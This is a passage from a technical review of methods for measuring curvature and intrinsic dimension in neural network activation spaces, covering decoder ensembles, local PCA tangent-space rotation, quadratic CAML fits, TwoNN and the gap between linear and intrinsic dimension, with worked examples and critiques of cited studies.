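This is the Gauss equation without the requirement that the two directions be perpendicular. The scalar curvatures at the centres of the four components were:

| Session | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.052 | −0.011 | −0.012 | −0.097 |
| Second | −0.048 | −0.035 | 0.009 | −0.047 |
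| Third | −0.024 | −0.048 | −0.019 | −0.040 |

Eleven of the twelve values are negative, which suggests saddle-like surfaces. In the first session, the sectional curvatures of components 1 and 4 were mostly negative across the pairs of latent variables, while the other two components had mixed signs. The paper describes scalar curvature as an average, but its formula is a sum over the 90 ordered pairs of directions, so a scalar curvature of −0.097 corresponds to an average sectional curvature of about −0.001. That may still not be negligible, because it corresponds to a radius of curvature of about 30, and the points in the whole cloud lie about 28 units from their mean, since each of the 774 channels has a variance of 1.

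Bias in the method could partly explain the negative sign. If the second derivatives were independent random numbers with a mean of zero, the product of A(i, i) and A(j, j) would average to zero, but the squared length of A(i, j) would always be positive. K would then be negative on average, and random errors in the fitted coefficients also push it toward negative values. A useful control would be to fit the same model to Gaussian data with the same covariance, which should have no curvature.

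The researchers checked the quadratic approximation by comparing its statistics, including means, covariances and higher-order correlations, with the flow's. The statistics agreed fairly well, but this doesn't test whether the curvatures agree. The link between curvature and behaviour is also unclear. According to the paper's introduction, the components most closely tied to whether the monkey's eyes were open or closed are less curved, but in the detailed results the most curved component is assigned to the eyes-open state.

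### When several decoders disagree

A single decoder defines a metric everywhere in its latent space, including places with no data. Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg (2024), in *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries*, address this by training several decoders with one shared encoder and averaging their pullback metrics. The average equals the metric from the mean Jacobian plus a term for how much the Jacobians vary. For example, if two decoders with one latent variable and one output have derivatives of 1 and 3, their metrics are 1 and 9, which average to 5. The mean derivative of 2 gives a metric of only 4, and the extra 1 is the variance of the derivatives. Distances therefore grow where the data don't determine the decoder, so the shortest paths tend to stay near the data.

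Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, applied this idea to two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. For each of several concepts, such as power-seeking, they trained an ensemble of VAEs on the activations and averaged the decoders' metrics. For 500 random pairs of activations, they divided the length of the shortest path under the averaged metric by the straight-line distance between the two latent points. They found that the ratios were often well above 1 and differed between concepts, and took this as evidence that the activation spaces are not flat.

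This evidence is weak because the path length is in units of activation space and the straight-line distance is in units of latent space. A decoder that multiplies every length by 3 would give a ratio of 3 for a flat surface. In Raval and colleagues' simulations, the ratio rose with the curvature of a sphere, so it may respond to curvature, but it can't separate curvature from scale. They also trained their VAEs independently, so the same latent point can stand for different activations in different VAEs. Averaging the VAEs' metrics at that point may therefore combine unrelated parts of the manifold. Syrota and colleagues' shared encoder reduces this problem.

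Calculating curvature from an averaged metric can also be misleading, even if the decoders share an encoder. Suppose that one decoder maps (x, y) to the point in a plane with Cartesian coordinates (x, y), while another maps it to the point with radius 1 + x and angle y. Both surfaces are flat, and both metrics are the identity at x = 0, but their average has an intrinsic curvature of −0.25 there. It is better to calculate the curvature for each decoder separately and report how much the results vary.

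### What the model adds to the data

The shape of the fitted surface between data points depends on the model's architecture and training, because the activations don't determine it. In *On Explicit Curvature Regularization in Deep Generative Models*, Lee and Park (2023) fitted autoencoders to 200 noisy points from a bowl-shaped surface. An ordinary autoencoder fitted a more curved surface when the points were noisier, because the surface bent to follow the noise. Adding a moderate curvature penalty to the training objective made the surface flatter and more accurate. On the same data, increasing the penalty brought the surface closer to a plane if the penalty was on extrinsic curvature and to a cylinder if it was on intrinsic curvature.

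Lee and Park chose the strength of the penalty using noise-free validation data, which an analyst of real activations usually doesn't have. Reconstruction error on noisy data may not be enough to choose it either. In a second experiment, they fitted eight latent variables to human poses, each described by 75 numbers. At the higher noise level, the test error on clean poses, in thousandths, was 2.37 with the intrinsic penalty, 2.40 with the extrinsic one and 2.44 with a third penalty that limits stretching. The standard errors were 0.08 to 0.09, so the fits were about equally good. Yet when they compared curvatures for one type of action, each curvature penalty gave the lowest values of the curvature it targeted. *Γ-VAE* (2024) also penalises extrinsic curvature, because ordinary VAEs often produce surfaces with sharp variations.

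The choice of activation function has a similar effect. A ReLU decoder has zero curvature except at its creases, however curved the data are. Tanh and softplus produce smooth bends. ELU is in between because its slope is continuous but its second derivative jumps at zero. Lee and Park use ELU, as does the normalising-flow study.

Fixing the topology can also determine the total curvature. Every smooth closed curve turns by at least 360 degrees, so a decoder with a circular latent space will produce a curve with at least that much turning, whatever the data. If the activations lie along a straight segment, the best fit is a thin loop that doubles back at both ends. Similarly, the total intrinsic curvature of a smooth surface is 4π if it has the topology of a sphere and zero if it has the topology of a torus, so the data can affect only where the curvature is concentrated. The days of the week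 in Llama-3.1-8B behave more like seven clusters than a ring, so a curve fitted by a circular decoder would have curvature in the gaps between the clusters, where there are no activations.

A flat latent space causes the opposite problem. It can't close up, so an ordinary VAE has to cut a ring open somewhere, and the curvature near the cut may be an artefact.

### Refitting and comparing second derivatives

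Equally accurate fits can have different curvatures, so the natural test is to fit the model again and compare the curvatures. Reconstruction error can stay almost the same even when curvature differs greatly. For example, adding the ripple 0.001 sin(100x), whose curvature reaches 10, to one decoder output changes the mean squared error by only about 0.0000005, whereas noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 contributes 0.01.

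Syrota and colleagues' test of distances is a good template for testing curvature. They retrained their models with 30 random seeds, measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images each time, and divided the standard deviation of each distance by its mean. Their ensembles gave more consistent distances than an earlier method, with both 2 and 50 latent variables. Curvature is likely to vary more than distance, because distances depend only on first derivatives.

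An analyst would apply this test to curvature by encoding the same held-out activations with every fit and comparing the curvatures there. Raw second derivatives depend on the latent coordinates, which differ between fits. The mean curvature vector doesn't depend on those coordinates, and it lies in activation space, so both its length and its direction can be compared across fits. The analyst should leave out fits with much higher reconstruction error, since their disagreement is weak evidence about the better fits.

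Changing only the seed is a weak test. Syrota and colleagues suspect that their ensembles underestimate uncertainty because every decoder trains on the same data. Models with the same architecture can also be biased toward the same shapes. The refits should include different activation functions, penalty strengths and, where the topology is in doubt, latent spaces. If the curvature changes substantially while the reconstruction error stays about the same, the data haven't determined the curvature. Even if the curvature is stable, all the fits could be wrong in the same way, so a further check is to run the procedure on a synthetic surface of known curvature with the same number of points, ambient dimension and noise.

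## Rotation of tangent spaces and local quadratic fits

A decoder describes all the activations with one set of weights, so its curvature at a point can depend on distant activations. Local methods use only the activations near the point and require no training. They either compare the tangent spaces at nearby points or fit a quadratic function to a single neighbourhood.

### From neighbours to an angle

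The tangent-space method has five steps:

1. Choose the neighbours of an activation p, either all activations within a radius r or the k nearest ones.
2. Run local PCA on them: subtract their mean, compute their covariance matrix and find its eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector.
3. Keep the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. They span the estimated tangent space at p.
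4. Do the same at a nearby activation q, then calculate the principal angles between the two spaces.
5. Divide the angles by the distance between p and q.

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on until there are d angles. If the columns of a matrix A are the eigenvectors at p and the columns of a matrix B are those at q, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles.

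Tangent spaces should be compared using principal angles rather than individual eigenvectors. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the data can rotate their eigenvectors within the tangent space without changing the space itself. This rotation does not affect the principal angles.

On the ring of radius 10, two points separated by an angle δ have tangent lines that also differ by δ, and the straight-line distance between them is 20 sin(δ/2). The ratio is therefore

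δ / (20 sin(δ/2))

which is 0.10004 for points 1 unit apart and 0.105 for points 10 units apart. The ring's curvature is 0.1, so the method works well for close neighbours. It fails for distant ones, because a principal angle is never more than 90 degrees. Points on opposite sides of the ring have parallel tangent lines, which gives a ratio of zero.

### Rotation depends on direction

If d is greater than 1, the rotation depends on the direction from p to q. Moving a short distance s in a unit tangent direction u tilts the i-th tangent direction towards the k-th normal direction by about

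s Σⱼ hₖ(i, j) uⱼ

where hₖ(i, j) are the entries of the second fundamental form. On a cylinder of radius 10, the tangent plane turns by 0.1 radians per unit around the tube, by 0.071 on a diagonal and not at all along the tube. A single neighbour can therefore miss the curvature completely.

Averaging over neighbours in many directions solves this. The quantity averaged is the sum of the squared principal angles for each neighbour, divided by the squared distance to it. Multiplied by d, the average equals the sum of the squared entries of the second fundamental form. On the cylinder, the average is 0.005, and multiplying by 2 gives 0.01, the square of the cylinder's only nonzero principal curvature.

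Principal angles have no sign, so they can't distinguish a dome from a saddle. The method of Cao and colleagues can, because it tracks normal directions instead. It projects a normal direction at p onto the normal space at each neighbour, then measures the component of the result in the tangent space at p. Regressing these components on the neighbours' tangent coordinates gives a d × d matrix, the Weingarten map, which is the second fundamental form for that normal direction, up to a sign convention. On the ring, a neighbour at angle δ gives a curvature of cos δ/10, or 0.0995 for a neighbour 1 unit away.

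### Noise, sparse neighbours and the wrong dimension

Noise tilts each estimated tangent space, and an angle can't be negative, so these errors usually make the rotation look larger than it is. Suppose that each tangent line on the ring comes from its own 100 neighbours, spread evenly over 2 units on either side, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 in each of 4,096 coordinates. This noise tilts an estimated line by only about 0.0009 radians towards any one normal direction. But there are 4,095 normal directions, and the tilts combine to about 0.055 radians. Comparing two such lines adds an error of about 0.078 radians:

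| Distance between points | True rotation | Measured rotation | Estimated curvature (true value 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.403 | 0.410 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.215 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.093 | 0.186 |

The same noise would give a straight line an estimated curvature of 0.078 at a distance of 1 and 0.157 at a distance of 0.5. In three dimensions, the noise would change the ring's estimates by less than 1%.

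*Curvature of high-dimensional data* (2025) addresses this bias by treating the estimated tangent space as a random variable and deriving the distribution of the curvature estimate. The true curvature is a parameter of this distribution, so an analyst with a good model of the noise can try to infer it from the biased estimates. A simpler check is to split one point's neighbours into two random halves and estimate the tangent space from each. Both halves surround the same point, so any angle between the two spaces is due to estimation error.

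A wrong value of the manifold's dimension d also causes false results, and d isn't easy to find independently. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux note that many dimension estimators approximate small neighbourhoods by their tangent spaces. Strong bending can therefore distort the estimate of d before anyone measures the rotation.

If d is too small, a flat surface can appear to turn. On a plane with d set to 1, PCA returns one direction from a disc of neighbours that vary equally in all directions. That direction is arbitrary, and two such directions differ by 45 degrees on average.

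If d is too large, the measured rotation can be too small or too large. On a noise-free ring with d set to 2, the second direction points towards the centre, so every point has the same tangent plane, the plane of the ring, and the measured rotation is zero. If noise contributes more variance than the bending does, the second direction is close to random at each point, which adds a false rotation of nearly 90 degrees.

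Sparse sampling leads to uneven neighbourhoods. Suppose that p's neighbours on the ring all lie within 4 units ahead of it, while q, 1 unit further on, has neighbours only within 4 units behind it. PCA returns roughly the tangent line at the middle of each neighbourhood, and those two places are 3 units apart. The measured rotation is therefore 0.3 radians over 1 unit, three times the correct value. Rotation can also be underestimated, because two points with exactly the same neighbours have identical estimated tangent spaces, however much the manifold bends.

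These errors are hardest to avoid where the manifold bends most sharply, because the number of points needed to estimate a tangent space accurately depends on the manifold's reach and curvature, as *Efficient Mean Curvature Computation on High-Dimensional Data Manifolds* (2026) notes.

### Neighbours from another piece of the space

Local PCA assumes that all the neighbours lie on one smooth piece of the manifold. If a flat floor meets a flat wall, for instance, a neighbourhood near the corner contains points from both. The estimated plane tilts from one towards the other, so the method measures a rotation even though both surfaces are flat. Activations might well form several pieces. Mabrok suggests, for example, that a language model could have separate clusters for different languages.

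Mackey and colleagues tested this in *How to track your tangent space*, using a network small enough to work out its structure. Its activations had 16 dimensions, and it performed two tasks. One was adding two numbers modulo 53 (the total wraps round to 0 after 52), and the other was reproducing a list of eight numbers, only two of them nonzero. The network placed the numbers to be added on two circles. The researchers held one task's input at zero while varying the other's, and found that four dimensions contained 99.5% of the variance from the addition task and eight contained 99.7% of the variance from the lists. The lists form 28 flat pieces, one for each choice of the two nonzero positions, and these pieces meet where entries shrink to zero.

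The researchers estimated tangent spaces in two ways. In the first, they found tangent directions among the network's inputs and multiplied them by the Jacobian of the map from inputs to activations. The results matched the known structure almost perfectly, even when the input directions came from PCA on just four nearest neighbours. In the second, they ran PCA on nearest neighbours among the activations, which gave noisier results that they attribute to neighbours from other pieces.

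The test is good evidence that contamination happens, but it gave the Jacobian method a considerable advantage because its inputs were simple and had a known structure. In a language model, the Jacobian also reflects input changes that fall between tokens, which no text can produce. Mackey and colleagues compared the two estimates in three language models, using each activation's 128 nearest neighbours from a sample of 1,000 text sequences. On a scale where 0 means no more overlap than random spaces and 1 means one space contains the other, the overlap was only about 0.05 in OLMo-2 7B and higher in Qwen-2.5 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B. They suspect the Jacobian estimate is the poor one in OLMo, so neither method is a safe reference for the other in a large model.

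### Fitting a quadratic function to each height

A quadratic fit can estimate the second fundamental form from a single neighbourhood, without comparing tangent spaces. The version most often applied to neural networks is CAML, which Li (2017) developed in *Curvature-aware Manifold Learning* to reduce the dimension of data. CAML uses curvature to avoid older methods' assumption that a small patch of a manifold can be flattened without stretching. Li judged it by how well it kept neighbouring points together, which doesn't test the accuracy of the curvatures.

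Kaufman and Azencot use CAML to measure curvature in image classifiers. They apply a singular value decomposition (SVD) to the neighbours' positions. The first d directions form the tangent frame and the remaining D − d are the normal directions. Each neighbour then has d tangent coordinates, t₁ to t_d, and a height fₖ in each normal direction. For each normal direction, a least-squares regression fits

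fₖ ≈ Σ gₖ(i) tᵢ + ½ Σ hₖ(i, j) tᵢ tⱼ

The slopes gₖ(i) would be zero if the tangent frame were exact. Including them prevents a small tilt in the frame from appearing as curvature. The numbers hₖ(i, j) form the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) for that normal direction. Its eigenvalues are the estimated principal curvatures, which Kaufman and Azencot summarise by their mean absolute value.

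With d = 10, each regression has 10 slopes and 55 distinct second derivatives, so it needs at least 65 neighbours. The tangent coordinates are the same for every normal direction, which makes the method fast even when there are thousands of normals. *Curvature Enhanced Data Augmentation for Regression* (2025) chooses CAML because it is fast and numerically stable, and generates extra training examples from the fitted surface.

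The eigenvalues, which are the principal curvatures, determine the scalar curvature but not always the full Riemann tensor. If there are three or more tangent directions, the tensor also depends on the eigenvectors, because two normal directions can bend the manifold along the same tangent directions or along different ones. *Analyzing Deep Transformer Models for Time Series Forecasting via Manifold Learning* (2024), which also uses CAML, describes the principal curvatures as fully determining the Riemann tensor, which is not true in general.

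Cao and colleagues compared their regression on normal directions with a quadratic fit. They sampled 1,000 to 20,000 points from a torus in three dimensions and used 100 neighbours for each estimate. Their method had lower errors for both mean and intrinsic curvature and was more robust to added noise. However, the quadratic fit they tested had no slope terms, so any error in the tangent plane caused an error in the curvature estimate. The comparison doesn't show that CAML would do equally badly.

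### Curvature across the layers of image classifiers

Kaufman and Azencot tested CAML on spheres and ellipsoids, whose principal curvatures have exact formulas. These surfaces are sensible tests of the regression, but they are much easier than the representation manifold of a network layer, because they bend towards only one normal direction and a layer's manifold may have thousands.

They then measured several convolutional image classifiers, including networks from the VGG and ResNet families. In the trained networks, the mean absolute principal curvature rose steeply in the early layers, levelled off for a long stretch, and rose again near the output. Untrained networks did not have this profile, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it. In untrained VGG networks, the curvature was close to zero in the last layers. Kaufman and Azencot also found that the increase in curvature between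 the last two layers correlated strongly with how well a network generalised.

Part of the final rise could come from averaging the curvatures over all normal directions. A ring of radius 10 has a curvature of 0.1 in one normal direction and zero in all others. In the last hidden layer of ResNet18, which has 512 coordinates, the ring's mean absolute curvature would be 0.1/511, or about 0.0002. In an output layer with ten coordinates, one per class, it would be 0.1/9, or about 0.011. The average for the same ring is 57 times higher in the output layer because it includes fewer zeros. The untrained networks don't rule this out, because a surface with no curvature has an average of zero at any width.

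The scale of the activations also matters, because a layer that shrinks the patch raises its curvature without changing its shape. To measure how much of the rise reflects a change in shape, one could multiply the curvature at each layer by the size of the neighbourhood and use the sum of squares over the normal directions instead of the mean.

### Neighbours made by editing an image

Images in a standard dataset are too far apart to serve as neighbours for a local fit. In *Curvature-based Comparison of Two Neural Networks*, Yu, Long and Hopcroft (2018) found that the activations of different images were on average about 320, 100 and 90 units apart in the three fully connected layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier.

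Yu and colleagues therefore generated close neighbours of each image. They treated each colour channel as a matrix and used SVD to write it as a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value that gives its strength. Deleting the weakest patterns changes an image very little, so they deleted between 1 and 22 of them from each of the three channels, which gave 22³ = 10,648 versions of each image. The activations of these versions were less than 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 units apart in the three layers, hundreds of times closer than those of different images.

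These neighbourhoods show how easily local PCA can give a misleading dimension. Only three numbers vary, one for each colour channel, but PCA on goldfish images needed an average of about 12 directions to account for 90% of the variance in the first of the three layers, and about 8 in the last. This is probably because the patterns are perpendicular to one another. Deleting them in order moves the image along a path that turns by 90 degrees at every step, so the path spreads over many directions even though a single number locates each point on it.

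Kaufman and Azencot instead deleted every possible subset of the ten weakest patterns, which gives a neighbourhood of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 images. This avoids the staircase, since each pattern can be present or absent independently of the others. Because the patterns are perpendicular, the images are the corners of a ten-dimensional rectangular box in pixel space.

The box is flat at the input, so any curvature in later layers must come from the network. The measurements don't show how the set of natural images bends, or how the activations of different natural images are arranged. This is an inference from how the neighbourhoods are built, and it means the results are closer to those of the derivative methods described earlier than to other estimates from neighbouring points. The box's directions are also unusual, because they cover only an image's ten faintest patterns, while real images also differ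 in their objects, lighting and viewpoint.

The corners of a box also make a poor sample for a quadratic fit. Each pattern is either present or absent, so there are only two positions along each axis of the box, too few to tell whether the path between them bends. For example, the bowl with height 0.05(x² + y²) has a curvature of 0.1 in every direction at its lowest point. At the four corners of the square where x and y are each 0 or 1, x² equals x and y² equals y. The heights there match those of the tilted plane 0.05(x + y), so a quadratic fit can't distinguish the bowl from the plane.

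With ten axes, the corners determine the 45 mixed second derivatives but none of the ten pure ones. Rotating the axes, as CAML does when it chooses a tangent frame, doesn't add the missing information. The quadratic fit is underdetermined if d = 10 and the tangent coordinates are a linear function of the deletions, and nearly so if the network bends the box only slightly. In that case, small irregularities in the coordinates can have a large effect on the fitted curvature. Using half-strength patterns as well as full and absent ones would give three positions along each axis, which is enough to determine the pure derivatives.

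The size of the box also affects the result. ResNet and VGG networks use ReLU, so their exact second derivatives are zero except at creases. A quadratic fit reflects the creases that cross the box, and a smaller box might contain none. Comparing trained and untrained networks is still informative because the inputs are flat in both cases. The comparison shows that training makes these networks respond less linearly to faint image details, but it doesn't establish that training increases the curvature of the image manifold.

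### Small residuals in six language models

Mabrok measured local geometry in six language models, two each from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Input passages from Wikipedia articles gave about 1,800 activations per layer. The highest intrinsic dimension in each model was between 19 and 22, estimated from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbours.

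Mabrok measured curvature in two ways. The first was the residual fraction, the share of a neighbourhood's variance that lies outside the main directions found by local PCA, and it was around 10⁻⁵ in all layers. The second was the rotation of the tangent space between neighbouring points, which estimates the size of the second fundamental form, and it stayed bounded across layers. Mabrok concludes that the activations lie on a smooth manifold with low curvature, which its tangent spaces approximate well.

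A residual fraction isn't a curvature, because it has no units and depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For points spread evenly along a curve, up to a distance r on either side of the centre, the variance along the tangent is r²/3 and the variance due to bending is κ²r⁴/45. The residual fraction is approximately their ratio:

κ²r²/15

On the ring of radius 10, this fraction is 0.011 for r = 4, 0.0007 for r = 1 and 0.000007 for r = 0.1, although the curvature is 0.1 throughout. A fraction of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a κr of about 0.012, so the curvature would be 0.012 if r is 1 and 0.00012 if r is 100. Mabrok gives neither r nor the number of neighbours, so the fraction can't be converted into a curvature.

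The fraction can also be small when the manifold is curved. Any 21 points lie exactly in a flat space of 20 dimensions, so a 20-dimensional fit to 21 points leaves no residual, whatever the shape of the neighbourhood. With a few more neighbours the residual can be above zero, but it still depends on how many directions the analyst keeps. The fraction is also small when the variances are very uneven. If one coordinate has 100,000 times as much variance as all the others combined, the first principal component alone leaves a residual of about 10⁻⁵, and the shape in the other coordinates hardly affects the result.

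The bound on the rotation is also weak evidence. Principal angles can't exceed 90 degrees, so dividing them by the distances between distinct points gives a finite value for any finite sample, including random noise. The angles themselves would be more informative. Two random 20-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, the size of the smaller models' activations, have principal angles between roughly 70 and 90 degrees. Much smaller angles between neighbouring tangent spaces would show that the spaces are related, unless they were estimated from mostly the same points.

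The sample is also very sparse for a 20-dimensional manifold. If 1,800 points were spread evenly through a 20-dimensional ball, the point nearest the centre would typically be about 0.7 radii away, and the nearest 100 would extend to about 0.87 radii. Such a neighbourhood covers most of the cloud, so a tangent space estimated from it is closer to a global average than a local one. Real activations are less evenly spread and may have denser regions, but a quadratic fit would still need at least 230 neighbours, about 13% of the sample.

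The results are compatible with a smooth, gently curved manifold, but they can't rule out strong bending at scales smaller than the gaps between activations. Repeating the measurement at several radii would help, because the residual fraction should quadruple when the radius doubles on a smooth curved manifold, whereas independent noise would make it fall. Mabrok recommends a similar check for the intrinsic dimension, which should stay the same as the radius changes. In the evenly filled ball, however, 1,800 points are too few to allow doubling the radius, because even the nearest neighbours are more than halfway to the edge.

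## The gap between linear dimension and intrinsic dimension

Fitting a tangent space or a quadratic function takes many close neighbours, which high-dimensional activations rarely have. The dimension gap needs only two numbers for the whole set of activations, its linear dimension and its intrinsic dimension. If points lie in a flat space of dimension d, at most d principal components account for all their variance. So if a layer has an intrinsic dimension of 18 but needs 200 components, its activations can't all lie in one flat 18-dimensional space. Researchers often conclude from such a gap that the manifold must be curved.

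A gap between linear and intrinsic dimension doesn't prove that the manifold is curved, because the activations could also form several flat pieces that point in different directions. The size of the gap also depends on how the analyst estimates each dimension.

### Two measures of linear dimension

The linear dimension used so far depends on a variance threshold, such as 90%. The participation ratio needs no threshold. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal axes, it is

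P = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If m axes have equal variance and the rest have none, P equals m. For the ring of radius 10, P is (50 + 50)²/(50² + 50²) = 2.

The number of axes needed to reach 90% of the variance can be far from the participation ratio when the variances are unequal. Suppose one axis has a variance of 100 and another hundred axes have a variance of 1 each. Reaching 90% of the total takes 81 axes, but the participation ratio is only about 4, because squaring the variances gives the weak axes much less weight. A gap based on one measure therefore can't be compared with a gap based on the other.

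### Intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

The most common estimator of intrinsic dimension in this work is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). For each activation, it computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and r₂ is the distance to the second nearest.

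If the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour, the nearest one is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. A ball m times smaller has m^d times less volume, so the probability that μ is greater than m is

m^(−d)

On a curve, half of the ratios are above 2. In 20 dimensions, half are above only 1.035, because the two neighbours are almost equally far away. The natural logarithm of μ has an average of 1/d, which gives the estimate

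d ≈ N / Σ log μᵢ

where N is the number of activations. For example, the ratios 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 10 have logarithms that add up to 4.68, so the estimate is 5/4.68 = 1.07, about right for a curve. Replacing each ratio by its square root would double the estimate to 2.14.

A few very large ratios can distort the estimate, so Facco and colleagues discard the largest 10% and fit a straight line to the distribution of the ratios instead of averaging their logarithms. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with extreme outliers, this changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16. On a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, TwoNN gave 2.01. Bending has little effect on the estimate when the two nearest neighbours are close enough.

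### A gap of about 180 in an image classifier

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) studied 14 image classifiers from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families, all trained on ImageNet. They recorded activations at pooling layers, fully connected layers and the ends of ResNet blocks, using 500 images from each of the seven largest categories. In most networks, the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension rose in the early layers and then fell steadily. In the VGG and ResNet networks, it peaked at 100 to 120. In the last hidden layer, measured with about 2,000 images from all categories, the estimate was between 12 and 25. Networks with lower estimates in this layer classified new images more accurately, with a correlation of 0.94 between the estimate and the error rate.

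They measured linear dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, the linear dimension was about 200, while the intrinsic dimension, estimated with TwoNN, was about 18. The linear dimension was generally 10 to 100 times the intrinsic dimension. They concluded that the activations lie on curved manifolds, and that networks may succeed by reducing the intrinsic dimension rather than by flattening the manifold.

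They also ran TwoNN on Gaussian random points with the same covariance as the VGG-16 activations. The estimate for these points was far higher and kept growing with the sample size, whereas the estimate for the real activations was low and stable. This shows that the real activations have structure that the covariance doesn't capture. That structure could be curvature, but it could also be clusters or separate pieces, which a Gaussian cloud also lacks.

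In VGG-16 with random weights, the linear dimension changed across layers much as it did in the trained network, while the TwoNN estimate stayed low in every layer, close to its value for the input images. The untrained network therefore also had a large gap between the two, so a large gap isn't evidence that the network has learned anything.

Language models have even larger gaps. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured the last token's activation in samples of 10,000 sequences, using models that included Pythia versions with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. TwoNN estimates of intrinsic dimension were around 10 whatever the layer's width. The number of components needed for 99% of the variance grew in proportion to the width, into the thousands, even when the words in each sentence were shuffled.

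The gap between linear and intrinsic dimension is larger in wider models, even on scrambled text. A simpler explanation than greater curvature is that a wide layer spreads small amounts of variance over more axes, and a 99% threshold counts nearly all of them.

### Flat pieces can produce a gap

The gap between linear and intrinsic dimension can be large even when nothing is curved. For example, the data could lie on 100 straight rods along 100 perpendicular axes, each with a small piece missing in the middle so that no two rods touch. One number locates a point on its rod, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. The variance is the same along every axis, so capturing 90% of it takes 90 axes, and the gap is 89.

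Isolated clusters can also create a gap between linear and intrinsic dimension. Seven tight clusters can span six linear dimensions, so the day-of-the-week clusters in Llama-3.1-8B could produce this gap even if no curve connects them.

The small trained network in *How to track your tangent space* has a gap of 6 between its linear and intrinsic dimensions. Each of its 28 flat pieces has dimension 2, but together they spread over eight dimensions.

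Large models may well have this structure. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) analyse a model of activations in which each concept has its own manifold inside its own flat subspace, and an activation is the sum of points from a few of these manifolds. They use this model as a precise case to study and don't claim that real networks follow it.

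Suppose there are 100 concepts, each with a ring in its own plane, and each activation contains five of them. Five angles describe each activation, but the activations together span 200 dimensions, so the gap is 195. Replacing every ring with a straight line would remove all the curvature but still leave a gap of 95. Most of the gap comes from different inputs using different concepts.

### The size of the gap is not an amount of curvature

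An ordinary sphere has a linear dimension of 3 and an intrinsic dimension of 2, so its gap is 1. Enlarging it from radius 10 to radius 1,000 lowers its principal curvatures from 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves the gap unchanged.

The gap also doesn't measure how much the manifold bends relative to the size of the point cloud. A wavy line in a plane has a gap of at most 1, no matter how many waves it has or how tight they are. The gap reflects how many extra directions the manifold reaches, while curvature is how quickly it turns towards them. It is therefore useful to compare the gap with principal curvatures on the same activations, as has been done for ResNet18.

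In higher dimensions, the gap can be negative. A 20-dimensional sphere has equal variance along 21 axes, and 19 of them are enough to capture 90% of the total. Its linear dimension at that threshold is 19, so the gap is −1, although the sphere is curved everywhere.

### Noise and unequal variances

Noise can add thousands of dimensions to the linear estimate. The table shows the ring of radius 10 in 4,096 dimensions, with and without noise of standard deviation 0.1 in every coordinate, assuming an unlimited number of points:

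| Measure of linear dimension | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of variance | 2 | 2,687 |
| 95% of variance | 2 | 3,392 |
| 99% of variance | 2 | 3,956 |
| Participation ratio | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The noise has a variance of only 0.01 per coordinate, compared with 50 along each axis of the ring, but over 4,096 coordinates it adds up to 29% of the total variance. Any threshold above 71% can therefore only be reached by including noise directions.

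Noise also raises the TwoNN estimate when the points are dense enough that noise affects the distances between nearest neighbours. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. TwoNN gave 2 for random subsets of about 1,000 points, where neighbours were far apart compared with the noise, and more than 2 for larger subsets. They recommend repeating the estimate on subsets of different sizes and looking for a range where it stays constant.

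Unequal variances can lower the estimate instead. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that if one coordinate varies much more than the others, neighbouring points differ mainly along it, and the measured dimension would be 1 whatever the true dimension is. Ansuini and colleagues demonstrated a similar effect with handwritten digits. They changed the brightness of each image by a random amount, the same for all its pixels. This added a direction in which the images vary, but the TwoNN estimate fell from about 13 to about 3.

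### Small neighbourhoods against the whole cloud

Instead of using TwoNN, one can compare the linear dimension of small neighbourhoods with that of the whole cloud. On a smooth manifold, the linear dimension of a small enough neighbourhood should be close to d. Using the same measure at both scales makes the comparison fairer.

The result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For points spread evenly along an arc of the noise-free ring:

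| Reach of the arc on either side | Variance along the first axis | Dimension at 90% | Dimension at 99% | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 98.9% | 1 | 2 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 95.8% | 1 | 2 | 1.09 |
| 16 | 83.5% | 2 | 2 | 1.38 |
| 31.4 (whole ring) | 50.0% | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

At a reach of 8, a 90% threshold gives a difference of 1 between the arc and the whole ring, while a 99% threshold gives no difference. The participation ratio changes gradually and has no natural stopping point.

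Measuring the local dimension at many neighbourhood sizes can give an estimate of curvature, which the gap alone can't, because the size at which the dimension changes depends on the curvature. At a 99% threshold, a curve of curvature κ needs a second axis once the arc reaches about 0.39/κ on either side, or 3.9 units on this ring. On a ring twice as large, the change would come at twice the distance.

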